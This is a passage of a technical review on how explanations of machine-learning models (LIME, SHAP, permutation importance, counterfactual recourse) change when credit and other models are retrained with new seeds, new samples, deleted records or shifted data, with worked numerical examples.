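The simplest way to measure the effect of the random seed is to retrain a model on the same data with the same settings and a new seed. Any effect of the retraining on the explanations then comes from chance. But LIME and SHAP also use random numbers, so experimenters need to know how much two explanations of the old model differ before they can attribute a change in the explanation to the new model.

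### Explainer noise as a control

Each LIME run draws new altered copies of the input, so it fits a slightly different linear model. Suppose that 1,000 queries estimate each slope with a standard error of 0.05, and that the true slopes for income and savings are 0.30 and 0.28. If the two errors are independent and normally distributed, a run ranks savings first 39 percent of the time, and two runs have different top features about 48 percent of the time. With 4,000 queries, savings comes first in 29 percent of runs. Reducing that to 5 percent takes about 34,000 queries.

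According to the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), researchers measure this noise by repeatedly generating explanations for the same input and model. Some count how many of the explanations are identical, while others average a distance or similarity between them. A lender could make its explanations repeatable by always giving LIME the same seed. The applicant would get the same explanation every time, but it would still be one of many that LIME could have produced. The lender would also no longer notice the variation.

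An experimenter can separate the effect of a new seed from explainer noise by using squared distances, which add up when the two sources of change are independent. Suppose a lender explains its March model twice and finds an average squared distance of 0.010 between the two lists of attributions. It then retrains on the same data with a new seed, explains the new model with fresh samples, and finds a squared distance of 0.030 from the old explanations. The new seed accounts for 0.020 of this and explainer noise for the rest. Top-k agreement can't be divided as simply, so for ranked lists the experimenter has to report both comparisons.

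Another option is to query both models on the same random copies. Before LIME drops the weaker features, the change in its slopes then depends only on the difference between the two models' outputs, so much of the noise cancels if the models nearly agree. But the result then depends on which copies were drawn.

### Separate seeds for the model and for SHAP

Hwang and colleagues include such a control in their experiments on SHAP. They measure the effect of training by varying the model's seed while keeping the explainer's settings fixed. They measure explainer noise by drawing new background data for a single trained model. Each test uses five runs, which give ten pairs of explanations for every person in the test set. The background has 100 rows, a size common in SHAP's official tutorials. The models range from a single decision tree to the FT-Transformer, a transformer-based neural network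 for tabular data. Computing one set of explanations for 9,000 borrowers took about 24 hours on a data-centre GPU, which partly explains why few organisations repeat their explanations.

The team used two small datasets, German Credit and Diabetes, and two large ones, ACS Income (from a US census survey) and Give Me Some Credit. On the small datasets, a new model seed generally changes the explanations more than a new background does, although this varies with the type of model. On the large datasets, explainer noise has a greater effect than the model seed.

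The first half of this pattern fits the idea that trained models can vary more when data are scarce. *Can we Agree?* (2023) also found that explanations from different models agree more when the sample is larger, although better performance did not always come with better agreement.

Explainer noise may exceed the effect of retraining on large datasets partly because of how the background is sampled. Two backgrounds of 100 rows from the 313 training records in Diabetes share about 32 rows on average, but two from the 36,000 training records in Give Me Some Credit share almost none, so explainer noise can be greater on the larger dataset. A larger background would reduce this noise, and 16 times as many rows would cut it to roughly a quarter. The finding therefore applies to backgrounds of about 100 rows, and a lender that uses more may find the reverse.

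The control is incomplete for one dataset, German Credit. Kernel SHAP, the main version in these tests, examines at most 1,024 groups of features, and when there are more, its seed setting doesn't fix which ones it picks. The limit covers every group for up to ten features, but German Credit's 16 features form 65,536 groups, so some explainer noise enters the comparisons between models on that dataset.

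Hwang's team also counted how often the three most important features changed between runs. Their highest figures for random background rows, shown in the table, all come from the FT-Transformer.

| Dataset | Records | Features | Pairs of runs with different top-3 sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% |

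These percentages appear to measure explainer noise alone, because the team report them next to results for two other ways of choosing the background, where they varied only the background and not the model's seed. Quoting 49 percent as the effect of retraining would therefore be a mistake.

The same comparisons look almost perfectly stable when measured by Euclidean distance. The share above the team's threshold rounds to 0 percent for every dataset and model. The two measures do differ, but the thresholds make the difference look larger than it is.

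For Euclidean distance, the threshold comes from a random model that spreads a total attribution of 0.4 over the features. With ten features, the team's formula gives a threshold of at least about 0.125. On Give Me Some Credit, explanations computed with random background rows are on average only 0.006 to 0.010 away from those computed with the full training set. Two such explanations are at most about 0.02 apart on average, so even large relative changes stay below the threshold.

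For ranked lists, the threshold is the average distance between two slightly shuffled copies of one ranking, about 0.3. Two sets of three features can have a Jaccard distance of only 0, 0.5, 0.8 or 1, so replacing a single feature exceeds the threshold. Pairs of rankings from the shuffling model would exceed it about 57 percent of the time. The figures in the table are useful as counts of how often the top three features changed, but they don't show that SHAP is less stable than the shuffling model. Hwang's team call their thresholds descriptive and don't present them as significance tests.

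The top three can change only because the third and fourth features swap places, so the team also compared the top feature. On Give Me Some Credit, again with the FT-Transformer, the top feature differed in 42.9 percent of comparisons when background rows were chosen at random, and in 32.0 percent when they were chosen by CTE ("compress then explain"), which selects rows to resemble the whole dataset. The CTE figure can come only from explainer noise because the team never combined CTE with new model seeds. The 42.9 percent figure appears to come from the same design, with the trained model held fixed.

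Pairwise figures make individual runs look less consistent than they are. If four of a borrower's five runs have the same leading feature and the fifth has another, four of the ten pairs disagree, even though only one run differs from the rest. On Give Me Some Credit, the feature with the highest average attribution over five runs ranked first in 70.2 percent of individual runs. On German Credit and Diabetes, it ranked first in 96 to 97 percent, so for most people in those two datasets, rerunning SHAP would not change the main reason for a decision.

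Confident predictions do not always have stable explanations. For one German Credit applicant whom the model rejected with high confidence, the explanation listed the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in the first run, but savings, checking account status and credit history in the second. On Give Me Some Credit, several types of model had less stable explanations for confident predictions than for uncertain ones. Only 6.7 percent of borrowers in this dataset get into serious arrears, so a borrower with a predicted risk of 4 percent is confidently safe but close to the average. The attributions add up to the small difference between the predicted risk and the average, so they may all be small, and a little noise can reorder them.

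One way to reduce explainer noise is to use a background that hardly varies. K-Means groups the training records into 100 clusters and uses the cluster centres as background rows. Hwang's team found that this greatly reduced the differences between runs. But on Give Me Some Credit, 78 to 90 percent of the K-Means explanations had a different top three from the explanation computed with the full training set. For the decision tree, which gives the clearest comparison, the figure was 89 percent with K-Means, 16 percent with CTE and 6 percent with random rows. For the neural networks, the models' outputs sometimes differed between the reference runs and the other runs, so the background may not account for the whole difference.

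K-Means explanations are stable but measure a different quantity, because a model's output for an average borrower isn't its average output over all borrowers. Suppose a model adds 0.3 to the predicted risk of anyone with a late payment, and one borrower in ten in every cluster has one. The average addition is 0.03, but a cluster centre, rounded to the nearest value in the data, has no late payment, so the model adds 0 for it. A borrower who always paid on time should get an attribution of −0.03 for this feature, but K-Means gives 0, however often the lender repeats the calculation.

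### Clusters of explanations from repeated training

An average distance between models doesn't show whether their explanations scatter evenly or fall into a few distinct groups. The lender's models A and B would form two such groups, one centred on income and the other on savings. Bensmail (2026), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, looks for such groups with a procedure called EvoXplain. It trains many models from one pipeline and computes an average SHAP or LIME explanation for each on the same held-out cases. It then scales the explanations to unit length and clusters them, choosing the number of clusters with the silhouette score, which compares each explanation's distance from its own cluster with its distance from the nearest other one.

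In an earlier version of the work, Bensmail reported two clusters among neural networks trained on the Adult income data. The clusters differed most clearly in capital gains, which had a strong negative attribution in one cluster and a weak one in the other. Two networks from different clusters gave the same person the same probability, 0.500, but clearly different attributions. The clusters reappeared when she split the data differently. However, networks of the same kind, trained in the same way on breast-cancer data, formed only one cluster, so a type of model that is stable on one dataset may not be stable on another.

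She also found two clusters for logistic regression on the breast-cancer data, but these came from varying the regularisation strength, the setting that controls how heavily training penalises large weights. With that setting fixed, only one cluster remained, as expected, because regularised logistic regression has a single optimum and a new seed should make no difference. The result is therefore evidence about updates in which a developer tunes the settings again, not about seeds.

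Clusters like these can be an artefact of how the analyst prepares the explanations. Suppose that half the models give the attributions $(1, 0.001)$ and the other half $(1, -0.001)$, a difference too small to matter. If the analyst subtracts the average explanation, $(1, 0)$, and scales the remainders to unit length, the two groups become $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, which are exact opposites and no longer show how small the original difference was. Skipping the subtraction doesn't fully fix this, because the silhouette score depends on relative distances. If the models within each group agree perfectly, the score reaches its maximum of 1 no matter how close together the groups are.

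Bensmail answers most of this objection in the October 2026 version. She doesn't subtract the average, and she rejects any clustering in which two cluster centres have a cosine similarity above 0.99 (an angle of less than about 8 degrees). The two groups in the example have a cosine similarity of 0.999998, so the procedure would not separate them. It could still separate $(1, 0.1)$ from $(1, -0.1)$, whose cosine similarity is 0.98, although the first feature dominates in both. An analyst therefore has to check which features distinguish the clusters. Bensmail also no longer describes sharply separate clusters for logistic regression, and now says that the explanation changes continuously with the regularisation strength.

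The new version's main result is that regularisation strength affects which genes an explanation names. Bensmail trained 10,000 logistic regression models to distinguish tumours from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes, using 100 regularisation strengths on each of 100 splits of the data. Clustering the LIME explanations divided the models into a strongly and a weakly regularised group. Average accuracy was 98.4 percent, and strongly and weakly regularised models differed by only 0.21 percentage points. But the gene HMGCS2 ranked among the 50 most important in 73 of the 100 splits for strongly regularised models and in none for weakly regularised ones. For the gene CCK, the counts were 2 and 87. Explainer noise would not favour the same gene in split after split. SHAP is deterministic for these models, so any differences between their SHAP explanations come from the models themselves.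 A developer who changed the regularisation strength during a routine update would replace part of the gene list while accuracy stayed almost the same.

Bensmail then varied only the seed on the same cancer data, using other types of model. For boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, the explanations clustered around a single explanation. A new seed affects these models only if training uses random subsets of the rows or columns, so she turned that option on and checked that the models differed. Most of the neural networks also had similar explanations, but for a minority the explanation pointed in the opposite direction.

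This reversal may be an artifact of using SHAP to explain the networks' raw score for one of the two classes. The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Suppose that one network gives the classes the scores 0 and $s$, and another gives them $-2s$ and $-s$. The difference is $s$ in both, so the networks make identical predictions. But the second class's score is $s$ in the first network and $-s$ in the second, so every SHAP attribution for that score has the opposite sign. Bensmail notes that a network's score and its probability can disagree in sign, so she doesn't compare SHAP values with LIME values. Anyone testing updates to a neural network can avoid the ambiguity by explaining the probability or the difference between the scores.

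### Text classifiers that differ only in their seeds

In *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019), Madhyastha and Jain compared attention weights, gradients and LIME explanations across text classifiers trained with different seeds. They found that changing the seed could make the explanations inconsistent.

Later work used far more seeds. Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert (2025), in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, trained the French language model CamemBERT 200 times to distinguish news reports from opinion pieces. The seed set the starting weights of the new layers, the order of the training articles and the choice of neurons temporarily switched off during training. They kept the 100 most accurate models, and the best and worst of these didn't differ significantly in accuracy. They explained only texts that all 100 models classified the same way.

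Models judged statistically equivalent can still differ in accuracy. The test set had 1,000 articles, so if accuracy was around 90 percent, the authors' test would treat two models as equivalent even if their accuracies differed by up to about 1.9 percentage points.

Bogaert and his co-authors explained the models with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a prediction back through the network's layers and gives each word a relevance score. The method needs access to the model's internals, so it isn't model-agnostic. It involves no random sampling, so differences between the explanations come from the models and not from randomness in the method. How far the results carry over to LIME or SHAP is uncertain, since those methods query the model on altered texts.

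The paper is mainly about how to measure such differences. Earlier work used a signal-to-noise ratio. The signal is the variance across words of each word's average relevance over the seeds, and the noise is the variance of each word's relevance across seeds, averaged over the words. Suppose two models give four words the scores $(4, 5, 6, 7)$ and $(2, 3, 4, 5)$, and another pair gives them $(4, 3, 6, 5)$ and $(2, 5, 4, 7)$. The averages are $(3, 4, 5, 6)$ in both cases and every score lies 1 away from its average. The ratio is therefore 1.25 for both pairs, even though the first two models rank the words identically and the second two give their highest scores to different words.

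Bogaert's team therefore prefer the correlation between each explanation and the average explanation. It is 1 for both models in the first pair, and 0.60 and 0.87 in the second. To avoid comparing an explanation with an average that includes it, they compute the average from 90 percent of the models and compare it with the explanations from the remaining 10 percent, repeating this until they have covered every model. However, the correlation does not show that one model in the first pair gives every word 2 points more than the other. To show such differences, they recommend adding box plots for individual texts.

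The authors compared models in which they adjusted all of CamemBERT's weights with models in which they froze the pre-trained layers and trained only the final classification layers. Explanations of the frozen models depended much less on the seed. For one text of 51 words, they kept only the seven most relevant words from each explanation. The explanations of the 100 frozen models contained only 10 different words in total, whereas those of the fully trained models included most of the words in the text. This fits the bounds that Meyer and colleagues derived, which limit changes in the gradient more tightly when the parameters change less. The detailed plots cover only one short and one long text, so they don't show how the contrast varies across articles.

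Even a precise average correlation can hide large differences between models. The paper reports a confidence interval for the average, which narrows as the number of models grows. In a hypothetical case with 100 models, the average correlation is 0.76 and its interval runs only from 0.72 to 0.80, but about 95 percent of individual models lie between 0 and 0.96. The paper's scatter plots show wide variation between models. Someone who receives an explanation gets it from one model and cannot tell whether its correlation with the average is 0.9 or 0.1.

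These explanations varied even though all the models agreed on the class of the text. In a 2022 study of risk-assessment models, Brunet and colleagues found that disagreement between models' predictions is not a reliable guide to disagreement between their Shapley-based explanations. Bensmail cites this result as a reason to study explanations directly.

### Seeds as a baseline for other updates

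Scheduled retraining usually changes the seed along with the data, so anyone who compares only the old and new models will count the effect of the seed as an effect of the data. In the lender's example, rerunning the explainer gave an average squared distance of 0.010, and a new seed on the March data raised it to 0.030. Suppose the lender now trains on September data and finds a distance of 0.036. If the seed matters equally on both datasets, the new data account for only 0.006, a sixth of the total. Without the other two comparisons, the lender might have concluded that the economy had changed the reasons for its decisions.

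The number of seeds matters because unusual explanations may be rare. If one training run in ten produces a reversed explanation, there is a 59 percent chance that five seeds will include no such run. It takes 29 seeds to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. Comparing every pair of models doesn't add training runs. Five models form ten pairs, and one unusual model affects four of them.

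Experiments with new seeds also cover only the models that a particular training procedure tends to produce. The Rashomon set can contain others that are equally accurate but have quite different explanations. In the extreme case of regularised logistic regression, every seed leads to the same model, so a seed test would find perfect stability. Yet Bensmail's gene rankings changed when she altered one setting. Since every run uses the same training records, a seed experiment also can't show how much an explanation depends on which people were in the sample.

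## Experiments that retrain on a different sample of the same data

A model's explanations may depend on which people are in its training data. To measure this, experimenters retrain the model on different records from the same population. Such updates also happen outside experiments, when a developer draws a new training sample or an organisation deletes people's records at their request.

These experiments vary greatly in how much of the training data they change. Two training sets that each contain a random 70 percent of the same records share, on average, 70 percent of their rows. Two independent samples from a large population share almost none, and deleting a single row leaves all the others in place.

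### Feature rankings over 100 random splits

Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, used 13 tabular datasets for classification and 13 for regression, with 7 to more than 13,000 features. They split each dataset at random into 70 percent training data and 30 percent test data, trained the models, ranked the features by importance, and repeated the process 100 times. Some of their importance measures, such as the coefficients of a linear model or the gradients of a neural network, work for only one type of model. They also applied permutation importance and Shapley values to linear models, random forests, boosted trees and neural networks.

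Their main measure of stability is average overlap. With $A_d$ and $B_d$ the top $d$ features in two rankings, it is

$$AO = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{d=1}^{k}\frac{|A_d \cap B_d|}{d}$$

Suppose one ranking begins with income, savings and age, and another with savings, income and age. The top-1 lists share no features, but the two top-2 lists contain the same features, as do the two top-3 lists, so the average overlap is $(0+1+1)/3$, or 0.67. Top-3 agreement would be 1, because it ignores order. The main results use the top ten features. The team also computed Jaccard similarity and a version of Kendall's tau, which counts the pairs of features that two rankings put in opposite orders.

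Stability was low overall and depended heavily on the dataset. The coefficients of a regularised logistic regression had an average overlap of 0.81 on one set of tumour data and 0.22 on DNase, another genomics dataset with more features than records. Random forests gave the most stable rankings on average, both with their built-in importance measure and with permutation importance. Shapley values and the neural-network methods gave the least stable rankings. But no method was the most stable on every dataset, so developers can't choose a stable method without testing it on their own data.

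Regression rankings were more stable than classification rankings, but chance may explain part of the gap. Two random rankings of $p$ features have an average overlap of $(k+1)/2p$, which is 0.42 for the top ten of 13 features and 0.0004 for the top ten of 13,244. Gan and colleagues single out linear and tree models as more stable on four regression datasets, three of which have 13 features or fewer. For the same reason, the 0.81 on the 13,244 features of the tumour data is more impressive than the roughly 0.9 that most methods reached on the 13 features of a wine dataset.

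On DNase, permutation importance with a random forest had an average overlap above 0.9, while every other method stayed below 0.3. The forest may have relied on the same few features each time, but ties could also produce this overlap. When there are many features, shuffling one column often leaves a forest's error unchanged, which gives that column a score of exactly 0. If most columns tie at 0 and the program lists ties in column order, the same features fill the top ten in every run. Checking whether the top features score clearly above 0 would show whether ties at 0 could explain such a high overlap.

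The low stability of Shapley values also depends on how the team averaged the values for individual records into one score per feature. Positive and negative SHAP values largely cancel when averaged, so a ranking based on signed values would be mostly noise. The comparison with permutation importance is therefore fair only if the team removed the signs before averaging.

Gan and colleagues conclude that importance rankings are less stable than predictions, but they measure the two on different scales. For classification, they compute the entropy of the classes that a record receives across the splits and take $e^{-\text{entropy}}$ as the prediction's stability. With two classes, this score can't fall below 0.5, even if every prediction is random, whereas the overlap between two rankings can fall to 0. The conclusion is plausible and fits the lender's models A and B, but the gap between the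 two scores doesn't measure how much less stable the rankings are.

They also found that in most datasets, the more accurate methods didn't have more stable rankings. Only two datasets showed a significant relationship between accuracy and stability, and one of these came from neural networks that scored almost 0 on both. The accuracies were often similar across methods, which makes a relationship hard to detect. Still, a developer choosing among models of similar accuracy can't use the small differences in accuracy to tell which will give stable explanations.

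The random seeds probably changed along with the training rows. The team ran most of the models on default settings, which make the random forest in scikit-learn, the library they used, draw new random numbers for each training run. The results for forests and neural networks therefore combine the effects of new rows, new seeds and explainer noise. This mixing matters most for the neural networks, because the team trained them for only two passes through the data in the classification tests, and the starting weights may still have had a strong influence. The results for linear models are easier to attribute to the rows, because the seed doesn't affect a regularised linear model that is trained to convergence. An experimenter could separate the effects of rows and seeds by training models with several seeds on each split and comparing the variation within splits with the variation between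 them.

The type of model that looks most stable can also depend on how much of the ranking is compared. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compares SHAP rankings of 47 features across 20 retrainings of each model. The linear model was the most stable over the full ranking, with an average rank correlation of 0.92 against 0.76 to 0.79 for the tree ensembles. But the tree ensembles were the most stable for the top five features, with Jaccard similarities of 0.80 and 0.76, while a neural network scored 0.38. Two lists that share three of their five features would score 0.43. The tree ensembles did worse on the full ranking because many unimportant features swapped places near the bottom, which wouldn't matter to an applicant who receives only the main reasons.

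Correlated features are one likely cause of unstable rankings. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) compares the SHAP rankings of the separate models in an ensemble, using heart-disease data from the Framingham study. Diastolic and systolic blood pressure were the two most important predictors in one model but ranked at the bottom in some of the others. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) attributes such reversals to correlation between features rather than to the explanation method, because the pairs of features that changed places under one method tended to do so under another. But the correlation between methods was only 0.47, so the method could also have a substantial effect.

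The same paper simulates repeated updates, with correlated features and 5 percent more noise in the data at every round. The rank correlation with the first model's explanation fell to 0.65 by round 10 and 0.18 by round 31, then recovered to 0.42 by round 50. The added noise means that more than the sample changed, but the result suggests that comparing each model only with its immediate predecessor can miss small changes that add up over many updates.

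### Error bars that include retraining

An error bar for a feature's importance can describe either one fitted model or the learning procedure that produced it. Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance to the Data Generating Process*, derive both kinds for permutation importance and the partial dependence plot. They define permutation importance as the increase in error after shuffling a feature's values, rather than the ratio of the errors with and without shuffling. A partial dependence plot shows the model's average prediction when the analyst gives every record the same value of one feature.

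For a fixed model, the uncertainty comes from the limited test data. Shuffling a feature changes the loss on each test record by some amount, and the standard error is the standard deviation of these changes divided by the square root of the number of records. For the learning procedure, the analyst trains $m$ models on different resamples, computes each model's importance $I_d$ on the records left out of its training, and averages the results to get $\bar{I}$. The estimated variance of this average is

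$$\left(\frac{1}{m} + \frac{n_2}{n_1}\right)\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{d=1}^{m}(I_d - \bar{I})^2$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the training and test sets. Without the term $n_2/n_1$, this would be the usual formula for the average of $m$ independent results. The refitted models aren't independent, because their training sets overlap. With 15 refits, each trained on 63.2 percent of the data, the correction makes the interval about three times as wide.

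An invented example shows how misleading an interval from one fitted model can be. The outcome is income plus savings plus noise with variance 1, and the two features again have a correlation of 0.99. A lender fits an ordinary linear regression to 632 applicants, tests it on another 368, and happens to get a weight of exactly 1 for each feature. Shuffling income raises the squared error by 2 on average, with a standard deviation of 4 across applicants, so the standard error of that average is $4/\sqrt{368}$, or 0.21.

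But income and savings are barely distinguishable in the data. Across fresh samples of 632 applicants, the weight on income has a standard deviation of 0.28 and falls between 0.45 and 1.55 in 95 percent of the fitted models. The importance of income is twice the square of its weight, so in those models it ranges from 0.4 to 4.8. The predictions hardly change, because the weight on savings moves the other way. If the lender can't collect fresh samples, it can retrain 15 times on random subsets of its 1,000 records. In a typical case, the importance of income would average about 2 across those models, with a standard deviation of about 0.7.

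| How the lender calculates the range | Importance of income |
|---|---|
| 95% interval from one fitted model | 1.6 to 2.4 |
| 95% interval from 15 refits, without the correction | 1.6 to 2.4 |
| 95% interval from 15 refits, with the correction | 0.8 to 3.2 |
| Range of 95% of models trained on fresh samples | 0.4 to 4.8 |

The corrected interval is for the average importance over all the models the procedure could produce, so the next model's importance can fall well outside it, as the last row shows. The spread of the 15 refits also understates how far the next model's importance could move, because the refits share much of their training data. The standard deviation of the importance is about 1.15 across fresh samples, compared with 0.7 across the refits.

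Molnar and colleagues tested their intervals on simulated data, where they could calculate the true value that each interval should contain 95 percent of the time. For permutation importance, they generated 1,000 records from a linear process and refitted each model on 15 bootstrap samples, which are random draws with replacement. The uncorrected intervals contained the true value only 25 percent of the time for linear regression and 42 percent for random forests. The correction raised these figures to 68 and 90 percent. When they drew fresh data for every refit, even the uncorrected intervals contained the true value 95 percent of the time.

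The correction is rough because it assumes that only the number of shared records matters, not which records they are. More refits don't solve the problem, because they narrow the interval without adding new data. Molnar's group recommend about 15 refits. *xplainfi* includes the corrected intervals. In its documentation's example, they are much wider than the uncorrected ones.

These intervals also don't account for bias. If the true relationship is curved and the analyst fits straight lines, every refit will be wrong in much the same way, so the models can be very similar and still wrong. The intervals differ from Fisher's model class reliance because they cover only the models that one training procedure tends to produce.

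Other methods use retraining to answer different questions. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) describes PIMP, which repeatedly shuffles the outcomes and trains a new model each time. The retrained models show how much importance a feature gets when it has no relation to the outcome, and the analyst compares the original model's score with those values. The comparison can show that a score is too high to be due to chance, but not how much the score would change if the lender trained on another sample.

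*RoSHAP* (2026) refits the model on many bootstrap samples and summarises each feature's SHAP values across them. In a simulation with ten relevant features, SHAP values from a single fit placed only four of them in the top 12 and gave the strongest one a score at or near zero. The combined scores identified the relevant features more consistently. The paper suggests that 10 refits, which take about a hundredth of the computation of 1,000, can be enough because 10 bootstrap samples together include almost every record. However, 10 refits give only a rough estimate of the spread, since a standard deviation estimated from ten values is typically off by about a quarter.

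Missing data are another source of uncertainty. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* extends the refitting method to global SHAP importance and finds that intervals are usually too narrow when the analyst fills each gap only once. Filling each gap several times with different plausible values gives better intervals. In a test on wine data, the researchers removed 40 percent of the values and replaced them with column averages. The model's error rose only from 0.41 to 0.48, but the estimated importance of alcohol, the leading feature, was far too low. A lender that changes how it fills gaps could therefore change its explanations without changing the sample.

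### Deletion requests

In the European Union, people can ask organisations to delete their personal data. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri, 2026) dates this right to 2014 for search engines and to 2018 for all organisations that control personal data. If a lender deletes some customers' records and retrains its model, the new model may reject other people who have followed advice based on the old model.

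Pawelczyk, Biega and colleagues (2022), in *On the Trade-Off between Actionable Explanations and the Right to be Forgotten*, studied worst-case data deletion. Their greedy algorithm calculates the effect of deleting each training record, removes the one whose deletion invalidates the most recourses, and repeats this on the remaining records for up to 14 deletions. The main tests used data on law students' grades and home-equity loans. A recourse counted as successful if it raised a person's predicted score above the median.

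For linear models, deleting five records invalidated up to 95 percent of recourses. For a model that approximates a very wide neural network, it took about nine deletions to invalidate a similar share. Deleting records at random had much less effect. The paper's abstract gives two deletions for the 95 percent figure and its introduction gives one, but the detailed results for these models give five and nine.

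A formula from classical statistics shows which records matter. In linear regression, deleting record $i$ changes the weights by

$$w - w_{-i} = (X^\top X)^{-1}x_i\,\frac{r_i}{1-h_i}$$

where $X$ is the table of training inputs, $r_i$ is the model's error on the record, and $h_i$ is the record's leverage, a measure of how unusual its inputs are. Suppose there is a single feature, there are 1,000 records, and the squared feature values add up to 1,000. A record with a feature value of 5 and an error of 4 changes the weight by 0.0205 when it goes. A typical record, with a value of 1 and an error of 0.5, changes it by only 0.0005.

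Changes this small can invalidate many recourses at once because the search methods stop as soon as they find a recourse that works. If every recourse has a feature value near 1 and scores 0.01 above the threshold, deleting the unusual record would invalidate all of them. Deleting about 20 typical records would do the same if every deletion pushed the weight in the same direction. The 95 percent figure therefore depends on the search's stopping rule as well as on the data.

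Real deletion requests are unlikely to single out the most damaging records. If five records in a dataset are critical and each person has a 1 percent chance of requesting deletion, the chance that at least one of the five is deleted is about 5 percent. An attacker would need access to the training data, or a good idea of what is in it, to target those records deliberately. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that developers could leave the most influential records out of training from the start. But when they removed the 15 most critical records and ran the search again, invalidation fell by at most 6 percentage points, because other records became critical.

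In *Towards Bridging the Gaps between the Right to Explanation...*, Krishna, Ma and Lakkaraju (2023) tested random deletions instead. They removed between 0.5 and 5 percent of the training records, retrained the model and checked whether the old recourses still worked, repeating this 100 times for each setting. They used the German Credit and Adult datasets and COMPAS, a set of criminal records. With logistic regression, recourses from Wachter's search method had a much lower success rate than those from the other methods, even when only 0.5 percent of the records were removed. Random deletion requests can therefore invalidate recourses that stop just past the decision boundary, although 0.5 percent of a large dataset is far more than the handful of deletions in the worst-case study.

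The neural-network results are harder to interpret because retraining can change a network's decisions even when the data stay the same. Some of the failures may therefore not be due to the deletions. On German Credit, removing more records raised every method's success rate to 100 percent. The original network had rejected only 27 people in the test set, and Krishna and colleagues suspect that the decision boundary moved so far that all of those people's recourses ended up on the approved side.

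They also propose a remedy called ROCERF, which looks for the closest recourse that would survive the deletion of any $k$ records. Retraining for every possible deletion is impractical, since there are about 8 trillion ways to remove 5 records from 1,000. ROCERF instead estimates how much deleting each record would lower the recourse's score and adds up the $k$ largest reductions. The recourse passes if its score would stay above the threshold after this worst-case drop. For nonlinear models, ROCERF first uses LIME to build a linear approximation around the applicant.

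With logistic regression, nearly all of ROCERF's recourses remained valid in almost every test. The table compares the average size of the changes required by ROCERF and Wachter's method.

| Dataset | Logistic regression, Wachter's method | Logistic regression, ROCERF | Neural network, Wachter's method | Neural network, ROCERF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.82 | 1.35 | 1.18 | 2.76 |
| COMPAS | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 3.07 |
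| Adult | 1.04 | 1.14 | 1.00 | 4.06 |

For logistic regression on the two larger datasets, the protection increased the change a person had to make by only 10 to 12 percent. For neural networks, the required change was two to four times as large, and the success rate varied more between datasets.

Krishna's group set $k$ to 0.5 percent of the training records, yet the recourses for logistic regression usually remained valid after the random removal of 5 percent. A margin that covers the worst few deletions can also cover many ordinary ones, which fits the contrast between typical and critical records. The group also proves that, for logistic regression, the extra change is at most proportional to $k/n$, where $n$ is the number of training records. This limit falls as the dataset grows if the number of deletions is fixed. But if a fixed share of customers ask for deletion, $k$ grows with $n$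 and a larger dataset doesn't lower the limit.

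## Studies of data shift, with and without retraining

A lender's applicant population changes when incomes rise, a recession starts or the lender enters another country. Data from before and after such a shift differ by more than chance, unlike two random samples from the same population. The lender may then apply its old model to the new applicants or retrain it on their data. Real updates usually combine a shift with retraining, so it is hard to tell which one changed the explanations.

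### A fixed model and a moving population

Suppose a linear model adds $w$ points for every £1,000 of income, and an applicant earns £35,000. If the features are independent, SHAP's attribution to income is $w(35 - m)$, where $m$ is the average income in the background data, in thousands of pounds. If $m$ is 30, income contributes $+5w$. If average income rises to 40 and the lender refreshes its background data, income contributes $-5w$. The applicant's score is the same, but income now counts against the applicant instead of in their favour.

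Both explanations are correct for their own background data. A lender that wants explanations to be comparable over time can keep the old background data. A lender that wants to compare applicants with their current competitors has to refresh it and accept that some attributions will change sign. Anyone interpreting an attribution later needs to know which background data the lender used.

Permutation importance depends on the spread of a feature, not its average. If a linear model gives income a weight of $w$ and its errors are unrelated to income, shuffling income raises the mean squared error by $2w^2$ times the variance of income. With $w = 0.1$ and a standard deviation of 10, the increase is 2. Adding 10 to everyone's income doesn't change the increase, but doubling the standard deviation raises it to 8. If the lender's applicants become more similar in income and the standard deviation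 falls to 5, the importance drops to 0.5.

Permutation importance measures how much a feature helps the model to be accurate, so it also depends on how income relates to the outcome. Suppose that each £1,000 of income used to add 0.1 to the outcome, as in the model, but now adds only 0.05. If income is independent of the other features, its importance halves from 2 to 1. If income now adds nothing, its importance falls to 0, although the fixed model still uses income as heavily as before.

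If the model is fixed, a counterfactual stays valid when the data shift, because the model still gives the same input the same prediction. But the counterfactual may become implausible. If rents double, for example, advice to earn £45,000 and pay £500 a month in rent is of little use, even though the model would still approve anyone who managed it.

A new search on the same model can also recommend a different change, because Wachter's preferred distance measures each change relative to the feature's typical spread. Suppose an applicant could win approval by raising income by 10, where the spread is 10, or savings by 6, where the spread is 5. The distances are 1 and 1.2, so the search recommends raising income. If the spread of incomes then narrows to 5, the distance for the income change doubles to 2, and the search recommends that the next applicant with identical details raise savings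 instead.

### Dated loans and transactions

Few studies follow a fixed model through real, dated records. In *CredWise*, Tiwari (2026) trained a boosted-tree model on 1.1 million LendingClub loans issued between 2007 and 2016, then ranked its 18 features by average absolute SHAP value on the 2017 loans and again on the 2018 loans. The borrowers changed noticeably. The population stability index measures how much a feature's distribution differs between two periods, and credit analysts often treat values above 0.25 as a large shift. For the share of available revolving credit in use, the index relative to the training years rose from 0.10 in 2017 to 0.33 in 2018. The default rate fell from 23.1 to 15.8 percent.

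The two SHAP rankings were nearly identical, with a rank correlation of 0.996 and the same top five features. For 18 features without ties, that correlation means two pairs of adjacent features swapped places. One swap must have been between tenth and eleventh place, since the top-ten lists differed by one feature.

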